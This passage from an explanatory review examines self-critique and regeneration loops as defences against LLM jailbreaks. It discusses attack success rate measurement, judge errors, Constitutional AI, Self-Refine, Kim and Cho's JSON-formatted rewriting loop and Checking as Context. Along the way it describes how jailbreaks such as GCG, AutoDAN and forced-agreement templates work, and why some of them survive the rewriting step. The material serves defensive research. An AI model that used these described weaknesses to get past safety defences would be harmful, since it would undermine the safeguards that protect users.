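# Self-Critique and Regeneration as a Training-Free Defence Against Jailbreaks

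## How generating, critiquing and regenerating is meant to stop a jailbreak

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a large language model to write something its developers trained it to refuse, such as malware or instructions for a weapon. Refusal training works fairly well against plain requests, but much less well when someone wraps the same request in a story, a programming exercise or a string of odd characters. Researchers have proposed many defences, including retraining the model on more refusals, screening prompts before the model answers, and passing the finished answer to a separate filter.

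Self-critique is among the easiest jailbreak defences to add because the model needs no retraining. The model first answers the prompt. Before the user sees that answer, the surrounding software prompts the model to critique it and then write a new one based on the critique. This approach assumes that a model can recognise harm when it reads an answer, even if a jailbreak tricked it into writing that answer. How well the defence works depends mostly on how often this is true.

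### Counting successful attacks

Researchers score both attacks and defences by the attack success rate (ASR). *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard formula, which is the number of jailbreak prompts that succeed divided by the number tried. If the ASR is 0.80 without a defence and 0.20 with it, a quarter of the attacks that would have succeeded still do. This ratio, the residual failure rate, is often more informative than the defended ASR alone, which may be low only because the attacks were weak.

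Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that an ASR counts goals met, but experimenters differ in how many tries they allow per goal. One published attack drew 392 answers to a request. If each answer has a 1% chance of being unsafe, the chance that at least one of the 392 is unsafe is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The same researchers sent 160 requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat, a 2023 model from Meta, and drew 50 answers to each at a high randomness setting. For 83% of the requests, their judge counted at least one answer as a success. By their own reading, many of those requests were harmless, which is a separate problem with the 83% figure. Two ASRs are comparable only if both tests allowed the same number of tries at the same kind of goal.

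Something also has to decide which answers count as unsafe. The oldest method is a fast but crude keyword rule, which counts an attack as successful if the answer contains no stock refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". In *Why Not Act on What You Know?*, Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025) tested the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 with a safety reminder in its prompt. For one attack, the keyword rule gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 56%, but when GPT-4o graded the same answers for harm from 1 to 5, they averaged 1.00, the lowest possible score. Presumably the model had refused or gone off topic without using any of the listed phrases.

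Language models now do most of the judging, and studies disagree about how well they do it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four such judges with 6,642 human labels and found them little better than chance. Those labels cover only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so they exclude all the easy refusals. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), the best judge agreed with human labels 82% of the time in one setting and 90% in another. The two findings are compatible if judges and humans disagree mostly on answers that look harmful at first glance, which are the answers that count towards an ASR. In *MultiBreak* (2026), the choice between two recent judges changed the ASR of the same models by about 30%.

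Judge errors can distort the measured effect of a defence. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected attack success rate (ASR) as the judge's hit rate times the true success rate, plus its false-alarm rate times the true failure rate. Suppose a judge has a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, and a defence cuts the true ASR from 0.80 to 0.10. The expected measured rates would be 0.74 and 0.18. The defence leaves 0.125 of the original ASR, but the measured fraction is 0.24, which makes the defence look less effective than it is. Judge errors can also make a defence look more effective than it is, if the judge labels harmful rewritten answers as safe because of their tone.

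Attackers prepare static attacks without reference to the defence they will meet, and tailor adaptive attacks to that particular defence. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) covers a related problem, malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. There, defences with a low static ASR reached an ASR of as much as 50% once an automated attacker could watch the results and revise. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that defences with near-zero ASR on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with a new attack. Static tests are still useful for exposing weak defences. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) argues that a defence's failure against publicly available prompts cannot be excused on the grounds that it was designed for harder attacks. Failing static tests is therefore strong evidence against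 a self-critique defence, but passing them is only weak evidence that it works.

Two attack families recur in these tests. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which Zou and colleagues introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), appends a string of odd characters to the request and improves it piece by piece, using the gradients of a model whose weights the attacker holds. The method of *AutoDAN* (2023) breeds readable, persuasive prompts with a genetic algorithm, recombining and mutating the best candidates until the replies contain no refusal words. (A different attack, by Zhu and colleagues, has the same name.)

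### Three samplings from one model

A language model writes by sampling: given some text, it draws a next token (a word or part of one), adds it to the text and draws again. The defence consists of three such samplings in a row, each with more text in front of it. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, set the procedure out in general form. With M for the model and x for the user's prompt, it comes to this:

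- first answer: y = M(x)
- critique: c = M(x, y, an instruction to criticise)
- regeneration: y′ = M(x, y, c, an instruction to rewrite)

The same model weights are used in every step, though an engineer could use a different model as the critic. One critique and one regeneration make a round, and the software can run several rounds, keeping the earlier answers and critiques in context. It also needs a rule for deciding whether to send an answer back for rewriting. The rule may use a yes or no that the software reads from the critique, or simply set a fixed number of rounds.

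The prompt x appears in all three lines. In ordinary use this is harmless, and the model needs the question to improve its answer. In a jailbreak, however, x is the attack, so whatever made the model comply is still in its context when it critiques and regenerates the answer.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction through In-context Alignment*, describe the same sequence as learning within the context. The model has a question, an answer and a mark for that answer, and it uses the mark to improve its next answer. They proved that a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, can do this in a much simplified mathematical setting. The marks act like training labels, so on this account the quality of the correction depends on how accurately the critic marks the answers.

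"Training-free" means that the defence doesn't change the model's weights. The engineer needs only a few fixed instructions and the ability to call the model more than once. Nobody has to collect examples or risk damaging an unrelated skill through retraining, and a customer who only rents access to a model can add the loop from outside. The correction lasts only as long as the conversation, so the model itself is unchanged when the next jailbreak arrives. The loop also adds running time, because one answer may now take three generations. Yi and colleagues add that the loop relies on the model's existing ability, so it may fail on a poorly aligned model.

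A safety reminder is also training-free, but the model receives it before answering. Xie and colleagues' Self-Reminder (2023), as Ding and colleagues describe it, wraps the user's request in sentences telling the model to be responsible and avoid harmful content. The model generates only one response, and the reminder has to counteract the jailbreak within the same prompt. Self-critique gives the safety instruction after the answer, so the model has a text to assess. If the jailbreak has disguised a request for a weapon as a table to complete, the completed table may reveal what the request concealed.

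### Where the loop came from

The sequence of critique and revision goes back at least to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, which used it to make training data. The researchers started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it about 183,000 prompts, some written by crowdworkers to bait it into harmful replies and the rest similar prompts generated by another model. After each reply, they told the model to identify what was harmful in it and then rewrite it without the harm. They took four revisions per prompt, drawing one of 16 written principles at random for each step. Finally, they trained a fresh model on the revisions, and this model answered users without the critique and revision steps.

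Several of the researchers' observations are relevant to the method's later use as a defence. The first revision almost always removed most of the harm, and later ones removed less. The model sometimes confused its role and wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, which they fixed by showing it worked examples. Skipping the critique and asking directly for a revision made small models do worse but hardly changed large models' harmlessness scores. In samples from the largest model, they found many critiques inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful than the original responses.

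These results do not directly apply to jailbreaks. Bai and colleagues' model wrote harmful first answers because nobody had yet trained it to avoid them, so an instruction to remove the harm gave it new guidance. A jailbroken model has already had that training, and the attack has bypassed it. *Constitutional AI* did not test whether the same instruction can overcome such an attack.

Madaan and colleagues moved the loop from training to inference. In *Self-Refine*, one model wrote an answer, gave itself feedback and rewrote the answer, up to four times, on seven tasks ranging from dialogue to code. Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average, but by at most 0.2 points in mathematics. The problem there was the feedback, since ChatGPT's comment on its own working was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. When an outside source told the model that an answer was wrong, the gain grew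 to more than 5 points, so the model could fix some errors that its own feedback missed.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, studied intrinsic self-correction, in which the model gets no outside feedback. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4 solved 95.5% at the first attempt, 91.5% after one round of self-correction and 89.0% after two. Llama 2's score fell from 62.0% to 36.5%. When the researchers used the true answers to decide when to stop the loop, GPT-4's score rose to 97.5%. They concluded that the models could not tell whether their own reasoning was correct, and so changed right answers as well as wrong ones.

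The same paper raises two objections that any self-critique defence should answer. The first is that a critique instruction often contains information that the original prompt lacked, and some of the apparent gain from self-correction disappears once that information goes into the first prompt. On one writing task, a better first prompt scored 81.8 by itself and 75.1 after self-correction. For jailbreaks, the equivalent comparison is with a good safety reminder in the first prompt. The second, more basic objection is that it is unclear why a model able to give the right answer would not give it the first time. Huang and colleagues argue that with a well-aligned model and a carefully designed prompt, the first answer should already be about as good as the model can manage, and more text can only move the model away from it.

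That argument has much less force against a jailbreak, which is very different from a prompt carefully designed to get a good answer. Someone has built the jailbreak to get a first answer that the model would not otherwise give. A second attempt could therefore do better, provided that the model can tell that something went wrong.

In *LLM Self Defense*, Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) tested that condition on its own. Their method, which other papers often call Self-Examination or Self-Exam, uses a second instance of a language model to check whether the finished answer is harmful, without showing that instance the user's prompt. If it classifies the answer as harmful, the system withholds the answer instead of rewriting it. Leaving out the prompt also leaves out the jailbreak, unless the answer repeats it.

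One test used 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from each of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-3.5 caught 98% of its own harmful answers and flagged none of the harmless ones. Llama 2 also caught 98% of its own, with a false alarm rate of 9%. When the question of whether the text was harmful came before the text instead of after it, Llama 2 wrongly flagged 42% of the harmless answers, including one about opening a spreadsheet.

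Phute and colleagues' test is too limited to support their conclusion that the method cuts the attack success rate to virtually zero. They hand-picked Llama 2 answers that were explicitly harmful, which makes them easy to recognise. They also could not get GCG to work, so they tested no optimised attack.

### Why judging might be easier than resisting

Self-critique is better suited to catching harmful text than mathematical errors, because recognising that a text explains how to build a bomb takes very little skill, while spotting a wrong step in a proof can take nearly as much as avoiding it. A separate critique also helps because many jailbreaks force the model to begin its answer with agreement, and the model then tends to continue in the same vein because that is the most likely continuation. The critique is a new piece of text written under a different instruction, so it does not continue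 from that opening.

Ding and colleagues measured the difference directly. They took 500 jailbreak prompts made with ReNeLLM, a method that rewrites a harmful request and nests it in an innocent-looking task. They asked five open models whether each prompt was harmful, then had the same models answer the prompts. The right-hand column of the table, taken from their prompt-by-prompt breakdown, gives the share of the prompts each model answered unsafely that it had also failed to recognise as harmful.

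| Model | Recognised as harmful | Answered safely | Unrecognised, among unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 53% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 92% | 35% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 8% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 21% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99% | 37% | 0.3% |

Four of the five models recognised far more jailbreaks than they resisted. The gap was widest for Qwen2.5-7B, which recognised 84% of the prompts but answered only 8% safely. Llama-3.1-8B had a small gap, and it was worse at recognising the jailbreaks that had worked on it. It recognised 67% of all the prompts but only 56% of the successful ones. A critic's average accuracy can therefore overstate how well a defence works, because the defence depends on the critic's accuracy on the prompts that got through.

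The researchers also found that harmful and harmless requests form two separable clusters in the models' final layer. Jailbreaking a harmful request shifts it towards the harmless cluster, and adding an instruction to judge safety shifts it back. The models' attention changes too. In Qwen and Gemma, the overlap between the 15 most influential words and the original harmful request rose from 0.16 to 0.33 when the model was judging. These results fit the idea that a jailbreak makes a harmful request harder for the model to recognise when it is answering than when it is judging. However, they are correlations in three small models and do not prove cause.

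The same paper's defence, SAGE (Self-Aware Guard Enhancement), uses the gap without a loop. A single instruction tells the model to check the request for harm, including harm hidden in a nested task, and then either refuse or help. This all happens in one pass, before there is an answer, so SAGE never regenerates. On three open models, it cut the average keyword ASR over seven attacks from between 57% and 74% to between 1% and 5%. A test that kept the check but removed the rule about how to respond is more useful for understanding self-critique. On Gemma 2, against two strong attacks, removing the rule raised the average harm score from 1.00 to 2.05, compared with 4.45 for the undefended model. Recognising a jailbreak therefore accounted for much of the reduction in harm, but the model still gave some harmful answers after being told to look for harm.

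Ding and colleagues' models judged prompts, whereas a critic in the loop judges an answer, usually with the prompt beside it. This may make the task easier, because the answer can show the harm openly, or harder, if the model is inclined to stand by what it has written.

### The arithmetic of what gets through

How often attacks succeed against this defence depends on three rates. Let s be the share of attack prompts whose first answer is unsafe, which is the ASR without the defence. Let m be the share of those unsafe answers that the critique misses, so that they are returned unchanged. Let r be the share of the caught answers whose regeneration is still unsafe.

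Of all attack prompts, then, a share s × m ends in an unsafe answer because the critique missed it. A further share s × (1 − m) goes back for rewriting, and r of that comes out unsafe again. Adding the two gives

final ASR = s × [m + (1 − m) × r]

The part in square brackets is the residual failure rate. Suppose an attack works on 80% of prompts (s = 0.80), the critique misses 5% of the unsafe answers (m = 0.05), and 10% of the rewrites are still unsafe (r = 0.10). The bracket is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.145, and the final ASR is 0.80 × 0.145 = 0.116. The loop has stopped about six in seven of the attacks that would have succeeded.

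Another attack might be just as likely to produce a bad first answer but also sway the later steps, because its text is still in the context. If the critique misses half of the bad answers and 60% of the rewrites fail, then m = 0.50 and r = 0.60. The bracket becomes 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.80, so four in five initially successful attacks survive the loop, and the final ASR is 0.64. Both attacks have an ASR of 0.80 without the defence, so the undefended ASR doesn't predict how well self-critique will work.

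The bracket can never be smaller than m or r, so the defence is of little use if the critic flags nothing or the model writes the same thing again, however well the other step works. Two simpler designs are special cases. LLM Self Defense replaces a flagged answer with a refusal, which sets r to zero and leaves s × m. Revising every answer without a critique, as Bai and colleagues tried, sets m to zero and leaves s × r.

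In the first of those cases, m can be calculated from published results. Ding and colleagues ran Self-Examination as a baseline, using 50 harmful requests per attack. On Gemma 2, AutoDAN succeeded with 48 of the 50 requests without a defence and with 1 when the model examined its own answers, so m was about 0.02. CodeAttack, which disguises the request as a programming task, also succeeded with 48 without a defence, and 43 of those survived self-examination, so m was about 0.90. These successes were counted with the keyword rule, which probably overstates the second figure, since GPT-4o's average harm score for CodeAttack fell somewhat further, from 4.28 to 3.36. Even so, the same model with the same critique instruction caught nearly all the harmful answers produced by AutoDAN and missed most of those produced by CodeAttack. A miss rate for self-critique should therefore be reported with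 the attack it was measured on.

The formula assumes that safe first answers stay safe. If a share b of them became unsafe when rewritten, the final ASR would rise by (1 − s) × b. Huang and colleagues saw a similar effect in mathematics, where models changed correct answers to wrong ones. Safe answers seem less likely to become harmful, because a refusal contains little to criticise, but a rewrite instruction does ask the model to produce something new while the jailbreak is still in its context.

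Extra rounds also help less than one might hope. An answer that the critique misses leaves the loop immediately, so a second round works only on answers that the first round caught but failed to repair. If m and r stay the same, a second round lowers the ASR from 0.116 to 0.051 in the mild case, but only from 0.64 to 0.59 in the severe one. The ASR cannot fall below s × m, which is 0.40 in the severe case, however many rounds follow. Assuming constant rates is also optimistic, because a prompt that has already beaten one rewrite is more likely than average to beat the next.

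## Self-Refine with formatting, which keeps the rewrite from obeying the attack

Kim and Cho (2025), in *Break the Breakout*, ran the full loop of critique and regeneration for up to ten rounds against several hundred jailbreaks. An earlier version by Kim, Yuk and Cho (2024), under the same title, has the same main results. The researchers wanted a defence for open models whose developers had concentrated on helpfulness and done little safety training. They tested two such models from 2023, Starling-LM-7B-alpha and Zephyr-7B-beta, and added Llama 2 7B Chat for comparison because it had thorough safety training. All three are small, with about 7 billion parameters.

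### How the loop runs

1. The model answers the prompt with no defence in place.
2. A separate classifier, the cost model, scores the answer for harm. If the score is zero or below, the loop ends and the user gets the answer.
3. If the score is positive, the software shows the model the prompt and the answer and tells it to summarise whatever is harmful, unethical or illegal in them.
4. The software shows the model the prompt, the answer and this critique, and tells it to write a harmless answer. The new answer goes back to step 2.

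After the last permitted round the software returns whatever the model has written, without another check.

Kim and Cho found that models with little safety training often gave poor feedback, apparently because they judged an answer by how well it followed the user's request. The instructions in steps 3 and 4 therefore describe the conversation as harmful from the outset, and the feedback follows the words "The problem with this response is that", so the critique has to find fault. Because these steps don't check whether the answer is harmful, the cost model alone determines which answers need rewriting, and the miss rate m in the formula for the final ASR is the cost model's, not that of the model under attack.

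The cost model comes from Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, who built it to guide the training of other models. Crowdworkers labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and they also ranked pairs of answers to the same question by harmlessness. Write C(y) for the score of answer y, y₁ for the more harmful answer of a pair and y₂ for the less harmful one. Let s be +1 for an answer with the label harmful and −1 for one with the label safe. Training then minimises the average of

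−log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁ × C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂ × C(y₂))

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The first term pushes the more harmful answer's score above the other's. The remaining terms push harmful answers above zero and safe ones below it, which is why the loop can use zero as its threshold. The developers' own description, PKU-Alignment's *Beaver's Cost Model*, lists it as a fine-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA. It is about as large as the models it guards here.

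Kim and Cho noticed that the cost model flagged some safe answers as harmful when its input also included certain jailbreak prompts. They therefore gave it only the answer, as Phute and colleagues had done with their critic. The algorithm in Kim and Cho's appendix still includes the prompt. The answering model, however, receives the jailbreak prompt again for both the critique and the rewrite.

### One round against 619 jailbreaks

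The test set had 619 jailbreak prompts. Kim and Cho made 392 of them by combining seven published templates with 56 harmful questions. Some templates force the answer to open with a set phrase, and others forbid common refusal words, assign the model an evil role or hide the request in code. Another 220 prompts came from automated searches with GCG and AutoDAN. The last seven distract the model with a task such as translating a sentence or running a program, and most of these are meant only to make it swear. The researchers drew 25 answers to each of these seven prompts and four to each of the others, for a total of 2,623 per model.

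They cut every answer off at 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. This probably favours the loop, because the rewriting instruction tells the model to begin with a refusal and explain the risks. A rewrite that refused for a paragraph and then complied would have lost its harmful part before the cost model scored it.

The table gives the ASR for each defence. The three versions of the loop each ran for a single round. In-Context Defense puts sample refusals into the prompt. SmoothLLM draws ten answers to randomly altered copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote.

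| Defence | Starling | Zephyr | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.741 | 0.797 | 0.119 |
| In-Context Defense | 0.550 | 0.633 | 0.006 |
| Self-Reminder | 0.488 | 0.644 | 0.022 |
| SmoothLLM | 0.479 | 0.487 | 0.104 |
| Loop, plain text | 0.020 | 0.053 | 0.000 |
| Loop, code formatting | 0.006 | 0.019 | 0.000 |
| Loop, JSON formatting | 0.005 | 0.018 | 0.000 |

With plain text, the residual failure rate was 2.7% for Starling and 6.6% for Zephyr. The other defences failed to stop at least 60% of the successful attacks on each model.

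The Self-Reminder row is relevant to Huang and colleagues' objection that a better first prompt might work as well. The reminder left Starling's ASR at 0.488, so the loop did much more than remind the model to be safe. The comparison is not quite even, though, because the rewriting instruction, which declares the conversation harmful and orders a refusal, is far more forceful than a reminder. Nobody could put that instruction in front of every user's question, and the loop can use it only because the cost model has already selected the answers to rewrite.

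The loop's lead is also much larger on models with little safety training. On Llama 2, In-Context Defense brought the ASR down to 0.006, which left the loop almost no room to improve on it. *SoK* (2026), a comparison of many attacks and defences, tested Self-Reminder on the newer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found an average ASR of 6.4% over nine attacks. The attacks and judges differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable with Kim and Cho's, but reminders do better when the model has some safety training.

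### The jailbreak is still there during the rewrite

Kim and Cho examined the failures and found that most arose in the rewriting step, though they give no count. In their example, the jailbreak contains an order to begin with a phrase of eager agreement, followed by a request for bomb-making instructions. The model complies. The model then correctly objects in its critique that making bombs is illegal and could help terrorists, but its rewrite opens with the same phrase and gives the recipe again.

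The critique worked here, but the model then had to rewrite its response with two instructions in its context, one from the defence and one from the attacker. In the plain version of the loop, only the label "Question:" separates the jailbreak from the defence's text. The model has to work out that it should examine the sentence after the label rather than obey it, and the attacker has worded that sentence to be as hard to ignore as possible. In the formula, such an attack raises r, the share of rewrites that are still unsafe, and a more accurate critic would not lower it.

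Kim and Cho addressed this by changing how the prompt and the first answer appear in the critique and rewriting steps. One version uses JSON, a text format that stores data as pairs of names and values. It puts the whole jailbreak in quotation marks as the value of "Question" and the first answer as the value of "Answer". The other version assigns them to two text variables in a few lines of Python. In both formats, quoted text is ordinarily data for a program to process, and a language model was presumably trained on enough code to treat it that way. In the bomb example, the model refused when given the same jailbreak and critique with the JSON formatting.

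Kim and Cho took the idea from jailbreaks that hide a harmful request inside JSON or code so that the model focuses on the formatting task and overlooks the harm. They reasoned that the same distraction could shift the model's attention from the jailbreak to rewriting.

JSON formatting cut the share of failed rewrites from 6.6% to 2.3% on Zephyr (from about 139 answers to 47) and from 2.7% to 0.7% on Starling (from about 52 to 13). JSON and code formatting differed by two or three answers out of 2,623, too few to show that either is better. Kim and Cho applied the formatting to both the critique and the rewrite at once, so some of the gain could have come from better critiques, although their diagnosis suggests that the rewriting step mattered more.

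None of the attacks was designed to get past this defence. The published templates were older than the loop, and GCG and AutoDAN were used to search for prompts that would produce a harmful first answer, not ones that would survive a rewrite. An attacker who knew about the formatting could try to write text that the model would treat as an instruction even inside quotation marks.

Research on prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in text that an AI agent reads, gives some idea of what to expect. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) took 649 injections that had worked on an agent and required a model to pass on the material as a JSON summary. Of these, 92 (14%) still succeeded, because the model could carry the instructions over into the summary's free-text fields. Kim and Cho use JSON differently, but in both cases the format leaves the attacker's words readable.

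*LTBD* (2026) reports a better result for markers that separate instructions from data. Forging the markers raised the ASR on Qwen2.5-7B only from 0.00% to 0.48%. The paper attributes this to training, which had given the genuine markers a meaning that their text alone does not carry. Kim and Cho use quotation marks without any such training. Spotlighting, another defence that marks off text and relies on instructions alone, had an ASR as low as 1% against static attacks but above 95% against an adaptive search in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

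### Why ten rounds were not much better than four

Zephyr's measured ASR over repeated rounds is very different from what it would be if each rewrite were an independent try with the same chance of failure. One round fails on 6.6% of Zephyr's unsafe answers, so with independent tries the ASR after k rounds would be 0.797 × 0.0665ᵏ, which is about 0.0035 after two rounds and practically zero after four.

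| Rounds | Zephyr, if rounds were independent | Zephyr, plain text | Zephyr, JSON | Starling, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.0035 | 0.029 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 3 | 0.0002 | 0.021 | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 0.00002 | 0.019 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| 10 | practically 0 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.004 |

After ten rounds, Zephyr's ASR with plain text was still 0.014, four times the rate expected after only two rounds if failures were independent. The rewriting step became less effective with each round, failing on 6.6% of the unsafe answers in the first, about 55% of the remainder in the second, 72% in the third and 90% in the fourth. Rewriting mostly failed again on the prompts where it had already failed.

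Besides the many prompts on which the loop usually succeeds and the few on which it never does, there must be some of intermediate difficulty, on which it succeeds after several tries. If there were only two groups, with 0.014 of all answers beyond repair and a constant failure rate for the rest, the first-round result would imply an ASR of 0.016 after two rounds, but the measured ASR is 0.029.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) analysed a similar pattern mathematically in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. They studied repeated attempts by models to solve 128 mathematics problems, and repeated attempts to jailbreak models with 159 harmful requests. For an item with success probability p, the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which falls exponentially. Averaged over all items, however, failure often fell much more slowly, as a power of k.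 They proved that this happens when enough items have a success probability close to zero. The easy items succeed within a few attempts, and after that the average depends on the hard ones. If "success" means a safe rewrite, the same reasoning explains why Zephyr's ASR fell quickly at first and then hardly moved.

Schaeffer and colleagues' attempts were independent, whereas each round of the loop starts from the answer that just failed. A harmful rewrite becomes part of the context for the next one, and the model may copy it. Some of the plateau may therefore come from each conversation's history rather than from the prompt. Drawing several rewrites from the same first answer would separate the two causes.

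The make-up of the test set may add to the clustering. Zephyr's final 0.014 is about 37 answers. The seven distraction prompts supplied 25 answers each, so two of them could account for all 37. Kim and Cho do not break down the remaining failures by prompt, so the plateau could come from hard requests for dangerous information or from a few prompts that make Zephyr swear.

In either case, changing the model's input helped more than repeating the same step. One round with JSON gave Zephyr the same ASR as five rounds with plain text (0.018), and each round avoided saves two generations. But formatting didn't remove the clustering. Zephyr's rewrites with JSON failed on 2.3% of unsafe answers in the first round and on about 28% of the remaining ones in the second.

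### The gate is also the judge

The experiment's most serious weakness is that the same cost model determines when the loop stops and which answers count as successful attacks. If the cost model misses a harmful answer, the loop returns it to the user and it does not count towards the ASR. The measured miss rate m is therefore zero by construction, and the residual failure rates above are estimates of r. Replacing every flagged answer with a stock refusal would have given a measured ASR of about zero for any model and any attack, even if the cost model missed half of all harmful answers.

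More rounds make this worse. Each rewrite is another chance for the cost model to misclassify a harmful answer as safe, which stops the loop and counts as a success for the defence. Some of Zephyr's fall from 0.053 to 0.014 may be due to such errors.

An ASR of 0.001 is lower than a fallible judge outside the loop would be likely to report. The best candidate judge in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), an ensemble of automated judges, passed 16.4% of hazardous answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. A judge with that false-alarm rate would report an ASR of about 0.38 for a model that never gave an unsafe answer. Kim and Cho report that their cost model is 95.6% accurate on test data related to its training data, so it too errs in a few per cent of cases. The loop could reach 0.001 because it had already rewritten the answers that this particular judge would flag, rightly or wrongly.

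Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, compared the Safe RLHF cost model with human judgement and found that most of the model's errors were false alarms. It passed only 230 of 1,000 answers from one model, although human experts confirmed that at least 842 of the 1,000 were safe. It reacted to words such as "dangerous" and "unethical" even when they appeared in a refusal. Pandit and colleagues trace part of the problem to the ranking term in the training formula, which raises the score of the more harmful answer in a pair even if both are safe. In Kim and Cho's test, such false alarms would inflate the ASR measured without a defence. They could also contribute to the plateau, since the loop would keep rewriting a harmless answer for as long as the cost model flagged its wording.

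The cost model also missed some harm. Of the 230 answers it passed, the experts judged 13 (5.7%) unsafe. If the same share of passed answers were unsafe in Kim and Cho's test, and every answer still flagged were truly unsafe, Starling's ASR after one round would be about 0.075 with plain text and 0.061 with JSON, instead of 0.020 and 0.005. The loop would still be a strong defence, but formatting would cut ASR by less than a fifth instead of by three quarters. This is only an illustration, because the share of unsafe answers among those passed depends on which answers the cost model is given.

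Pandit and colleagues were promoting their own cost model, and other researchers rate the original more highly. *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* (2026) still uses the Beaver models as its main judges. It reports that they agreed well with human labels on 100 answers, including 81% agreement on helpfulness, compared with 79% for GPT-4o.

How safe the answers appear also depends heavily on the cost model. After one plain-text round, the cost model passed 95% of Zephyr's answers, but 71% contained none of the refusal phrases in Kim and Cho's keyword measure. The loop left only 20% of the answers alone, so at least 63% of the rewrites must have lacked every phrase on a list that includes "sorry", "cannot", "illegal" and "unethical", despite an instruction to begin with a refusal. Many of these rewrites may be safe. In one example shown to human raters, the user had asked how to manipulate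 people for personal gain, and the answer kept the jailbreak's gleeful opening but recommended honest relationships. The keyword rule would count that as a successful attack. Neither measure shows how many of the other rewrites were like this one, and Kim and Cho report no human check of the safety verdicts.

The trained gate also limits what the experiment can show about self-correction, because the model under attack never had to notice that anything was wrong. Outside help can matter a lot. On a test of common sense by Huang and colleagues, GPT-3.5 improved from 75.8% to 89.7% when the researchers used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, but fell to 38.1% after one round without them. Kim and Cho's gate is more legitimate, because a company can run a cost model on live traffic, whereas nobody has an answer key for real questions. But the defence is training-free only for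 those who can use a classifier someone else has trained on human labels. The experiment shows that a weakly aligned model can usually repair an answer once told that the answer is harmful. It does not test whether such a model could find the harm by itself, a problem Kim and Cho had run into when they wrote the feedback instruction.

### How helpful the rewritten answers were

A bare refusal is safe but not very useful, so the rewriting instruction also calls for a constructive alternative. Kim and Cho measured helpfulness with the cost model's companion, a reward model that scores how well an answer serves the user. They counted only safe answers, since the reward model gives high scores to harmful answers to harmful requests. For the loop, they counted only answers that went from harmful to safe.

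| Defence | Starling | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.47 | 5.01 |
| In-Context Defense | 2.70 | 2.76 |
| Self-Reminder | 2.43 | 2.23 |
| SmoothLLM | 4.16 | 3.30 |
| Loop, plain text | 4.18 | 5.44 |
| Loop, code formatting | 3.86 | 4.83 |
| Loop, JSON formatting | 3.89 | 5.09 |

The loop's answers scored well above those of the two defences that add text to the first prompt, and above Llama 2's undefended score of 2.02. Formatting lowered the scores slightly, perhaps because safer answers tend to be less helpful, as Kim and Cho suggest.

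Zephyr's apparent gain from the plain-text loop, from 5.01 to 5.44, is weak evidence that rewriting improves answers. The first figure averages the 541 answers that were initially safe, and the second averages 1,980 that were not. The two sets mostly answer different prompts, so the difference could reflect the prompts as much as the rewriting.

The researchers then asked GPT-4 to compare Starling's answers after the loop with formatting to Llama 2's after the plain loop, putting safety first and helpfulness second. Starling won or tied in nearly 78% of the comparisons. Three human raters made similar comparisons but seldom agreed. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.17, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4's agreement with the individual raters was even lower, at 0.04, 0.075 and 0.13. Kim and Cho judged the human results too unreliable to use, so their claims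 about helpfulness rest on the reward model and GPT-4.

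## Checking as Context, which stopped one attack and not another

Kim and Cho's loop relied on a trained classifier to find harmful answers. Wang and colleagues instead had the model under attack judge its own answers, a method they call Checking as Context (CaC). They tested it on Llama 2 7B Chat and on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model from 2023 that is much easier to jailbreak. On Vicuna, the basic version stopped nearly every GCG attack but almost no AutoDAN attacks.

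### One critique and three ways of using it

After the model answers a prompt, the software asks it, "Isn't this a harmful, offensive, illegal, or improper response that you should not provide?" The model's reply, the critique, stays in the conversation while the model writes a new answer. The user sees only the new answer. The software doesn't check the critique for a yes or no, so the model writes a second answer even if it found nothing wrong with the first. The residual failure rate is the share of unsafe first answers whose replacements are also unsafe. A mistaken critique matters only if it leads the model to write a worse replacement.

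The checking question is leading. Wang and colleagues also tried two shorter wordings, which worked about as well. They suspected that the rhetorical tone and the list of possible faults help the model check accurately, but the wording may instead push it to say yes. In one of their examples, the model refuses three harmful requests, for a hacking script, a bomb recipe and a guide to identity theft. When asked the checking question after each refusal, it agrees that the response was harmful, so it seems to have judged the request instead of the response.

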